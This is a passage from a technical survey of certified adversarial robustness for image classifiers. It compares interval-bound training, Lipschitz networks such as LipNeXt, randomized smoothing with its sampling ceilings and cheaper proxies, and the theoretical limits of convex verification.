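| | Intervals only, re-tuned | 51.0% | – | 35.4% |
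| | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| | AD-CERT's teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, re-tuned | 39.8% | – | 30.7% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| | AD-CERT's teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0 |

The figure of "about 0" for the teachers comes from only ten images per test, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds. It may be too low for TinyImageNet, since De Palma's teacher was certified on 17.4% of 500 images from that dataset.

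At 8/255, AD-CERT's student network has a certified accuracy of 35.8%, within a point of its 36.7% accuracy under attack. A better verifier could therefore add almost nothing, and any real improvement has to come from a different network. Making the student certifiable lowers its clean accuracy by nearly 20 points compared with the teacher. The teacher also does better under attack, at 42.0%, so it may well be the more robust of the two in practice, but its accuracy under attack has no proven lower bound.

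### Doubts about the comparisons

Kaulen and colleagues argue that tables like this one are a poor guide to which method is best. Each method has settings, such as α, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most publications report one setting per test without explaining the choice. A method can then look better just because its developers chose a different trade-off or searched longer for good settings.

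To test this, they gave four methods the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and used an automatic search to find the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Older methods improved a great deal. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP rose from 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy, as originally published, to 76.8% and 59.9%. On TinyImageNet, SABR rose from 28.9% and 20.5% to 40.6% and 28.9%. After re-tuning, MTL-IBP, a method published in 2024, has a certified accuracy on TinyImageNet 2.5 percentage points higher than AD-CERT's, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

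The search brought little improvement at 8/255. All four methods performed similarly, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Once tuned, pure interval training, which dates from 2018, comes within half a point of AD-CERT. The researchers treat differences of up to half a point as noise, because results vary by about that much when a network is retrained with the same settings from a different random start. AD-CERT's average lead over earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is 0.37 points.

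They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings using a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method. They still used the test images to choose settings for their own record figures, to keep them comparable with earlier work. All the certified accuracies on these benchmarks are probably somewhat higher than the networks would achieve on new images, though the certificates remain valid for the images the verifier checked.

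SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than AD-CERT at 8/255. Its design limits how fast its outputs can change, and it is not a ReLU network and does not train on interval bounds. It does much worse than AD-CERT at the smaller radii, but De Palma takes its lead at 8/255 as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at that radius.

### Networks with a known slope

A function f has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input:

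|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ K · (distance from x to x').

For two classes, let the classifier answer "yes" when f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative. If f(x) is positive, then anywhere within distance r of x the score is at least f(x) − K·r. That stays positive as long as r is less than f(x)/K. The same argument works for negative scores, so the certified radius is

|f(x)| / K.

For a linear classifier, K is the Euclidean length of the weight list, which gives the formula from the first section. With more than two classes, the score of the chosen class can fall while the runner-up's rises. If the list of scores moves by at most K·r in Euclidean distance, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2·K·r. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2·K. With K = 1, the panda's margin of 1.2 over the gibbon would certify a radius of 0.85.

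Running the network once gives the margin, and K is the same for every input, so a certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary answer. It also requires no search that could time out. Finding a useful K is difficult. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that nearly every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but that its value is unknown after training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an easy estimate, but it is usually far too high.

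Suppose one layer turns (a, b) into (3a, b) and the next turns (a, b) into (0.5a, 2b). Their constants are 3 and 2, so the product gives K = 6, and a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of only 0.1. But together the two layers turn (a, b) into (1.5a, 2b), which never stretches a change by more than 2. With K = 2, the same margin certifies a radius of 0.3. The product is too high because the first layer stretches a most and the second stretches b most. It would be exact only if both layers stretched the same direction most. The error compounds with depth. If the same pair of layers occurs ten times in a row, the product is too high by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049.

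Orthogonal layers avoid the problem. A matrix is orthogonal if multiplying by it preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does. Such a matrix stretches no direction more than another, so there is no mismatch between layers, and a stack of any depth has a constant of exactly 1. Between the layers, ReLU never stretches a change, but it erases any change from one negative number to another, so designers of these networks often prefer functions with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, such as the absolute value.

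In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) bound several layers jointly with one matrix condition instead of multiplying separate constants. On 121 tabular datasets, this gave accuracy 3% to 13% higher than an earlier kind of Lipschitz layer, but they did not test it on images.

Even a network with K = 1 may have tiny margins, so developers train for the margin directly. One method subtracts √2·K·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the loss is low only if the correct class outscores every other class by that much. Brau and colleagues give an example using one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

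### LipNeXt

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and performed poorly on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. In January 2026, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a network of the same name with up to two billion parameters. It reaches that size by using less computation to keep matrices orthogonal and to combine neighbouring pixels.

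An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each matrix, which would spoil its orthogonality. Some earlier designs add a penalty that pulls the matrix back, but this only gets it close. Others compute each orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers by a fixed formula, which the program has to evaluate for every layer at every step. LipNeXt starts with an orthogonal matrix X and multiplies it by a small rotation:

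new X = X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and A comes from the gradient of the loss. The program makes A skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. For such a matrix, exp(A) is always a rotation. In two dimensions, for example, if A has zeros on the diagonal and −θ and θ off it, exp(A) is a rotation by the angle θ.

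Computing exp(A) in full takes too long for large matrices, but large networks train in small steps, so A is small. When its size is below 0.05, LipNeXt approximates exp(A) as I + A + A²/2. This matrix is not quite orthogonal, because multiplying it by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4 instead of I, an error of less than two millionths. These errors build up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. Leaving out this correction reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

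An image classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Most do this by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same small set of weights (the kernel) everywhere. Hu and colleagues consider convolutions that treat each channel, or layer of the image, separately and wrap round at the edges. They state a theorem that such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

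A kernel with three weights in a row, (a, b, c), shows why. To preserve distances, a convolution has to turn any two separate pixels into patterns whose position-by-position products add up to zero. For pixels two places apart, the patterns overlap only where a meets c, so ac = 0. For adjacent pixels, ab + bc = 0. Together, these conditions allow only one non-zero weight.

The published proof uses a different argument, and its last step does not follow. It shows that the squares of the weights add up to 1 and that the weights themselves add up to 1 or −1, but the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both conditions. On a ring of three pixels that kernel does preserve distances, so the theorem as stated is slightly too general. It holds whenever the image is wide enough that the kernel cannot wrap round and overlap itself twice, which is true of any realistic photograph.

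LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, and then a sixteenth of them shift one pixel in each of four directions (up, down, left and right) while the rest stay in place. The transposed matrix undoes the mixing, and another orthogonal matrix and an absolute-value step follow. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

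The table gives the ImageNet results. Its radii are Euclidean distances and can't be compared with those in the earlier table. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, a change of length 1 spread evenly moves each value by about two thirds of an 8-bit step, though an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels. The networks marked "yes" were also trained on artificial images generated by a diffusion model.

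| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
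| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 3 points at 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. The 8-point gain is over a network about forty times smaller, the only earlier one with a result at that radius. At 36/255, the lead over BRONet shrinks to half a point when BRONet uses generated images, although LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still almost 5 points higher. LipNeXt might also gain from such images. On CIFAR-10, generated images and a larger network together raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 81.7%.

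The advantage in training speed is clearer. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt needs 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight graphics processors, while BRONet, with less than a tenth of the parameters, needs 10.5 minutes. Part of the speedup comes from low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that the claim that K = 1 then depends on rounding throughout the process.

Larger networks help, but slowly. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide, which takes about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper stopped helping at 64 layers. Training for a larger radius also still greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. The two-billion-parameter design classifies 57.0% of them correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, and it certifies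 barely more than half of those.

LipNeXt borrows some of its layout from transformers but leaves out attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input. Attention multiplies inputs by one another, and a product such as x² has a slope of 2x, which grows without limit, so a standard attention layer has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

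## Certifying by adding random noise

The methods described so far need the network's weights, and most of them work well only on networks that developers trained or built to be certified. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee covers that answer, not the network's answer on the original input, and it holds for networks of any size or design.

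The noise is Gaussian, which means that each pixel value changes by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The network that classifies the copies is the base model, and the smoothed classifier answers with the class that the base model gives most often. Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea to certify the first ImageNet classifier, but their guarantee was weaker than it could have been. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote can support. Suppose the base model gives the winning class on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

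σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and the base model classifies 90% of the copies as "panda", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At 99% the radius is 1.16, and at 60% it is only 0.13.

The linear classifier from the first section can be used to check the formula, because its true radius is known to be 2.4. Its score was 12 and its weight list had length 5. Noise with σ = 2 changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, so the score stays positive with probability Φ(1.2), or 88.5%. The formula then gives a radius of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, and any other σ gives the same radius.

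### The worst possible base model

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues work out which base model would make an attack easiest. An attacker who moves the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes can change only so much. At any point z, copies become more or less common by the factor

exp((δ·(z − x) − |δ|²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Copies far ahead become more common and copies behind become rarer.

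The only known fact about the base model is that it votes "panda" on a share p of the original cloud. The attack does most damage if those votes lie where it thins out the copies most. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "panda" on the side the attack moves away from and another class on the other side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another, implies that no other base model with the same p loses more "panda" votes.

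For the near side to contain a share p of the cloud, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Moving the cloud a distance r towards it reduces the panda's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). That proves the radius. It also shows that no one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the model with the flat boundary is a possible base model and its answer changes just beyond that distance.

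A particular smoothed classifier can still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, a base model with a one-dimensional input might output "no" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "yes" everywhere else. With σ = 1, 55% of the votes at x = 0 are "yes", so the certified radius there is 0.12. But that share is lowest at x = 0, so the smoothed classifier outputs "yes" everywhere and no attack can succeed.

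### Counting the votes

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Find a lower limit on p from the count, using a method that gives too high a limit with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
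4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the radius formula. If not, abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is about 0.989, which gives a radius of 2.29σ. The observed share of 0.99 would have given 2.33σ, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly here.

It costs more when the base model is nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p might be slightly below 1. The lower limit is the p for which 100,000 agreeing votes in a row would have a probability of 0.001:

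p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993.

The radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the model is. With 10,000 samples the ceiling is 3.2σ, and raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a language model that classifies network traffic, using only 200 samples per certificate. On one dataset the median radius was 0.456 for σ = 0.25 and 1.826 for σ = 1. Both are 1.83σ, the ceiling for 200 samples, so the number of samples limited at least half of the radii.

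α is the chance that a certificate is wrong because the noise happened to be favourable. Certifying 50,000 images with α = 0.001 would be expected to produce up to 50 false certificates. With 100,000 samples, though, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

Answering without a certificate takes far fewer samples. The program classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and abstains if the leading class's advantage over the runner-up could be due to chance. With α = 0.001 and votes for only two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 of the 100 votes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images it would have got wrong anyway, but an attacker can also force it to abstain.

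The share p has to be a share of all the noisy copies, which is easy to get wrong. AuditVotes, a published defence, filters out some of the copies before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that its theorem uses shares of the remaining votes, while its proof is about shares of all copies. Suppose the filter keeps half the copies, and 90% of those are for "panda" and 10% for "gibbon". The filtered share of 90% would give a radius of 1.28σ. As shares of all copies, however, "panda" has 45% and "gibbon" has 5%. For two such shares p and q, Cohen and colleagues' general formula is

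(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

which gives only 0.76σ. An attack can move copies into the filter as well as across the boundary between classes.

### How much noise to add

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four noise levels.

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
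| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. For σ = 0.25 it is 0.95, so no image can be certified at radius 1.0.

Large images tolerate more noise than small ones because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the noise averages out. This helps smoothing on ImageNet when perturbations are measured by Euclidean distance, but for other distances the number of pixels becomes a serious obstacle.

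The best σ also varies from image to image, but a program can't just choose it for each input, because the proof compares two votes taken with the same noise, and an attacker who changes the input might also change the chosen σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) solve this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by choosing σ with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. Within that radius σ stays constant, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. Each certificate is allowed a 0.05% chance of error, to keep the total within the permitted 0.1%. The proofs have been checked by computer in Lean.

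On ImageNet, this method certified 48.0% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method that adapts σ. The same kind of classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, certifying 52.4% at radius 1.0. But at radius 2.0 the fixed-σ classifier certified nothing, while the one that chooses σ for each image certified 17.0%. Choosing σ for each image therefore mainly helps a developer who wants one classifier to cover a wide range of radii.

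### Removing the noise before classifying

Smoothing can be applied to any base model, but one trained only on clean images usually does badly on noisy ones, so its vote is weak and its radii are small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base models on noisy images. In 2020 Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate stays valid because the proof holds for any base model, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

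Their denoisers were not good enough to compete with noise-trained classifiers. This changed with diffusion models, image generators that learn to recover pictures from noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a diffusion model with a classifier, both publicly available, without training either further.

The only adjustment is to match the noise levels. At each step t, a diffusion model has learned to recover an image x from

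√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a is a known number for that step. Dividing by √a gives x plus noise with variance (1 − a)/a, so the program picks the step where this equals σ². On the model's own pixel scale, σ = 0.5 requires a = 0.8. The program then multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8 and asks for the clean image.

A diffusion model takes hundreds of steps to generate a picture from scratch, but here a single step is faster and works better. Each further step adds new noise, and the model then fills in details that may belong to the wrong class.

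The denoised image is still not quite the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write it as

x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

so any error in the estimate reaches the classifier. They search for noise that the diffusion model misjudges in a way that confuses the classifier, and train the classifier on the results. This is adversarial training aimed at the denoiser's mistakes.

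The table shows certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025, using the best σ for each radius.

| Work | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
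| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

The 2022 CIFAR-10 figures include some further training of the classifier. The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points, and the lead at radius 0.5 could easily be chance. The improvement at radius 3.0 is too large to be chance. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 results are still better at the two smaller radii, probably because Carlini and colleagues used a larger classifier trained on many more images.

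*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds noise inside a network with a limited slope and reports 56.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. Its tables also give non-zero accuracy at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.25. The voting certificate can't exceed a radius of 0.95 at that noise level, so those figures can't come from it. The paper also has a second certificate, the margin divided by 4, which is valid only if the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. The theorem in the paper proves that limit for a single block, but it doesn't follow for the full network, because two such blocks in a row could have a constant of 4.

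Smoothing certifies far more images than the Lipschitz networks in the previous section. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, less than half of what Carlini and colleagues certified in 2022 using smoothing and fewer than a billion parameters. Their classifier had the advantage of extra training images. LipNeXt's certificates have no chance of sampling error, and each takes one run of the network instead of the 10,000 used for smoothing.

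### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. An uncertified answer from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate from the 110-second figure that certifying 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours on a single card. Newer hardware is faster, but the base models have also grown. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing with a diffusion model, using only 10,000 copies.

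Several methods published in 2026 avoid most of this sampling, but each gives up part of the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single run. The surrogate's predictions may be too high, so they correct them with a calibration set. For each calibration image, they take the surrogate's prediction and subtract a lower limit on the share obtained by proper sampling. With 999 images and a permitted error rate of 5%, they would take the 950th smallest difference and subtract it from every later prediction.

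The method's certified accuracy on the images tested was within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary smoothing with a fixed number of samples. Training the surrogate requires sampling, so the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 uses.

With the surrogate, the guarantee no longer holds for each individual input. In ordinary smoothing, the 0.1% chance of error comes from the noise and applies to every image, however unusual. But the surrogate's error rate is an average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so it could be wrong about every image of some rare kind. Running it again would give the same wrong result.

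A more serious gap appears if the surrogate also supplies the answers. The proof guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same throughout the ball, but it covers the surrogate's answer only at the centre. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker who moves the input within the ball might change its answer. The calibration also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has chosen. To get the promised protection, a developer would still have to answer by voting.

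*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. The method treats most of the network as linear around the input, so Gaussian noise in the image becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge turns the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Drawing thousands of samples from it is quick because each sample has one number per class instead of one per pixel. The method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

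Lin and colleagues compute a statistical lower limit from these samples and say this preserves the guarantee. But the limit covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the error from treating the network as linear. The linear approximation is accurate only for small noise, and on an ImageNet-sized image with σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 97, roughly a hundred times the radii in question. If the approximation overstates p, the certified radius is too large, and the procedure would not detect this. The method therefore produces an estimate of the radius rather than a sound guarantee.

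Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without training on noisy images. This is a reason for caution, because ordinary sampling measures p quite precisely. If the approximation gives a much higher p for the same model, the approximation is probably wrong.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) are more explicit about the trade-off in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. Their proxy certificate is a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, an attack both succeeds and passes the test at most 5% of the time.

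Unlike the surrogate's calibration, this one allows for attacked inputs, and only the original image has to resemble the calibration set. The reasoning is the same as for the vote. The rate of false approvals on noisy copies is also an average over Gaussian noise, so a small change to the input can raise it only by a limited amount. For a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the simplest version has to keep the measured rate below

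Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 2.7%

to guarantee 5% under attack.

With those settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images, whether or not the answer was right, using 2,000 runs per image. The proxy approved 56.1% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Combining the two, with ordinary smoothing used only on images the proxy rejected, approved 72.4% using an average of 829 runs per image.

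The proxy also gives no guarantee for individual inputs. If it approves 56% of inputs under attack, a 5% rate means that up to one approval in eleven could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the rate might be higher for a particular class or group of inputs, and that an unlucky calibration set can push the overall rate above 5%. An attacker who can choose the starting image would look for those weak spots. The proxy seems better suited to a system that receives mostly ordinary inputs than to one facing a determined attacker.

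### Inputs that mix numbers and categories

Gaussian noise makes sense for pixels but not for words or for categories such as a person's occupation. For these, the noise replaces or removes items at random, and the certificate covers a limited number of changed items. Many systems take both kinds of input. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that certifying each kind separately does not certify the two together.

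Suppose a loan model uses one number and one category with two values. The noise switches the category in 10% of copies and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the number, and the base model votes "approve" on 99% of copies. An attacker who changes only the number must move it by at least 2.33σ to change the decision. Changing only the category can't change the decision. At worst, the 1% of "reject" votes all come from copies with a switched category. Changing the category makes those copies nine times as common, so "reject" gets 9% of the vote, which is still short of a majority.

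An attacker might change both the category and the number. In the worst case, the copies that vote "reject" are those with a switched category and a number more than 1.28σ above the original, which make up 10% of 10%, or 1%, of all copies. After the attacker changes the category, 90% of copies have the new value, so "reject" reaches half the vote if 56% of those copies vote for it. This happens once the number has moved by 1.42σ. Moving the number by 2σ or changing the category would be safe alone, but doing both might not be.

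Delattre and colleagues derive a formula for this joint worst case. For each permitted change to the categories, the formula ranks the noisy copies by how much more common the whole attack makes them, finds the cut-off that matches p, and computes the share of votes left after the attack. The certificate uses the lowest of these shares.

They tested it on tabular data and on a safety filter for memes, using cases where the picture and the text are each harmless but the combination is not. For the filter they don't require a majority. It flags a meme as unsafe if the share of "unsafe" votes is above a lower threshold τ. For changes to the picture alone, the radius becomes

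σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With p = 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 1.28σ to 2.56σ, but the filter will also flag more harmless memes. By comparison, a defence that classifies random samples of the words and pixels could not certify any of these memes. The unsafe meaning depends on the picture and the text together, and it is usually lost when parts of both are missing.

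## Why certified radii are small

Certificates use different measures of distance, so their radii have to be converted before they can be compared. If an attacker changes each of d pixel values by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d, so a certificate with Euclidean radius r covers it only if ε is at most r/√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and √d is 388. A radius of 1 therefore guarantees the answer against changes of up to 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image file. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees the answer against changes of up to 2.3/255 per value.

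Converting a per-value certificate into a Euclidean one also loses a great deal. An attacker can put a whole Euclidean change into one value, so a per-value certificate of 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03. Moving k values across their full range, from 0 to 1, is a Euclidean change of length √k, so a Euclidean radius of 3 covers any change to nine values, which is three colour pixels.

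On CIFAR-10, two very different approaches give similar results after the conversion. The best network trained against per-value changes of 2/255 certifies about 65% of test images, and so does smoothing with a diffusion model at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

A person would not notice a change of 0.66/255 per value, and probably would not notice one of 2.3/255. The table gives the Euclidean length of some other changes to a 224 × 224 image.

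| Change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| One black pixel turns pure red | 1 |
| Every value moves by one 8-bit step | 1.5 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.7 |
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 12 |
| A sticker on 1% of the image changes each value there by half its range | 19 |
| Every value moves by 16 steps | 24 |
| The whole image brightens by a tenth of the range | 39 |

The change that made the model label the panda a gibbon moved each value by about one step, so a certificate of radius 1 would not have covered it. Per-value attacks in computer vision usually change each value by up to 8 or 16 steps. Cullen and colleagues add that these certificates are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift the picture.

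Radii could be this small because the proofs are weak, because the task itself rules out larger ones, or because the networks are too small or trained on too little data. Each cause would need a different remedy.

### Limits of the proofs

Many verifiers bound each ReLU unit separately, as a function of its input s. The tightest convex region around an undecided unit's graph is a triangle, bounded by the lines 0 and s from below and by CROWN's line from above. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that a family of methods can do no better than using this triangle for every unit and solving the resulting problem exactly. They computed that best possible bound for a range of small networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over a thousand machines.

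The bound was often loose. For one adversarially trained digit classifier, attacks that changed each input value by up to 0.1 raised the error to 15.9%. A fast verifier could prove only that the error was at most 71.3%. The best triangle bound lowered this to 61.6%, and an exact solver given an hour per image lowered it to 34.4%. For a network of the same design trained on a verifier's bound, the figures were much closer: 13.4% error under attack, and upper bounds of 18.3% from the fast verifier, 17.2% from the triangle bound and 14.5% from the exact solver. The barrier therefore matters most for networks that were not trained to be certified.

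The pair of units from the section on verifiers, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows one way past the barrier. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the triangles allow the two outputs to sum to 3. But since x₁ is at most 1, the first output is at most 1 + x₂ and the second is at most 1 − x₂, so the sum is at most 2, which is its true maximum. These bounds still treat each unit separately, but they use its individual inputs instead of only their total. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a fast verifier on bounds of this type that did better in its experiments than the best possible triangle method. Branch-and-bound also gets past the barrier, by splitting the undecided units.

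Handling many units together helps too, but no convex method is exact for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which a layer with two outputs, u₁ and u₂, can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0, so the verifier cannot prove a minimum above 0.

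Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, even for a verifier that handles whole layers jointly. They also give two remedies, which are to divide up the input region and to add units that make the network easier to analyse without changing its function. Adding units does not always help a verifier that analyses units one at a time. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that such a verifier is inexact on every ReLU network that computes some simple functions of several inputs, such as the larger of two numbers.

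Interval bounds have stricter limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels. A classifier can be robust around each point at any radius below 1. But with only three points, there is no ReLU network of any shape for which interval bounds can prove robustness around every point at all of those radii. For networks with one hidden layer, the limit also applies at smaller radii. With nine points and a radius of 0.5, interval bounds cannot prove any such network robust around every point, although a network of this kind that is robust around all nine exists.

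The three-point theorem depends on perturbation sets that almost touch. Interval analysis is more promising when there is space between the classes, and Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that networks suited to it can approximate other functions. Classes of photographs seem to have such space between them at a radius of 8/255, since people still recognise the photographs after changes of that size.

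AD-CERT's results at 8/255 showed that weak verification is also no longer the main problem for networks trained to be certified. Interval bounds may still limit these networks indirectly, because the training favours networks that suit them.

### Smoothing and the number of pixels

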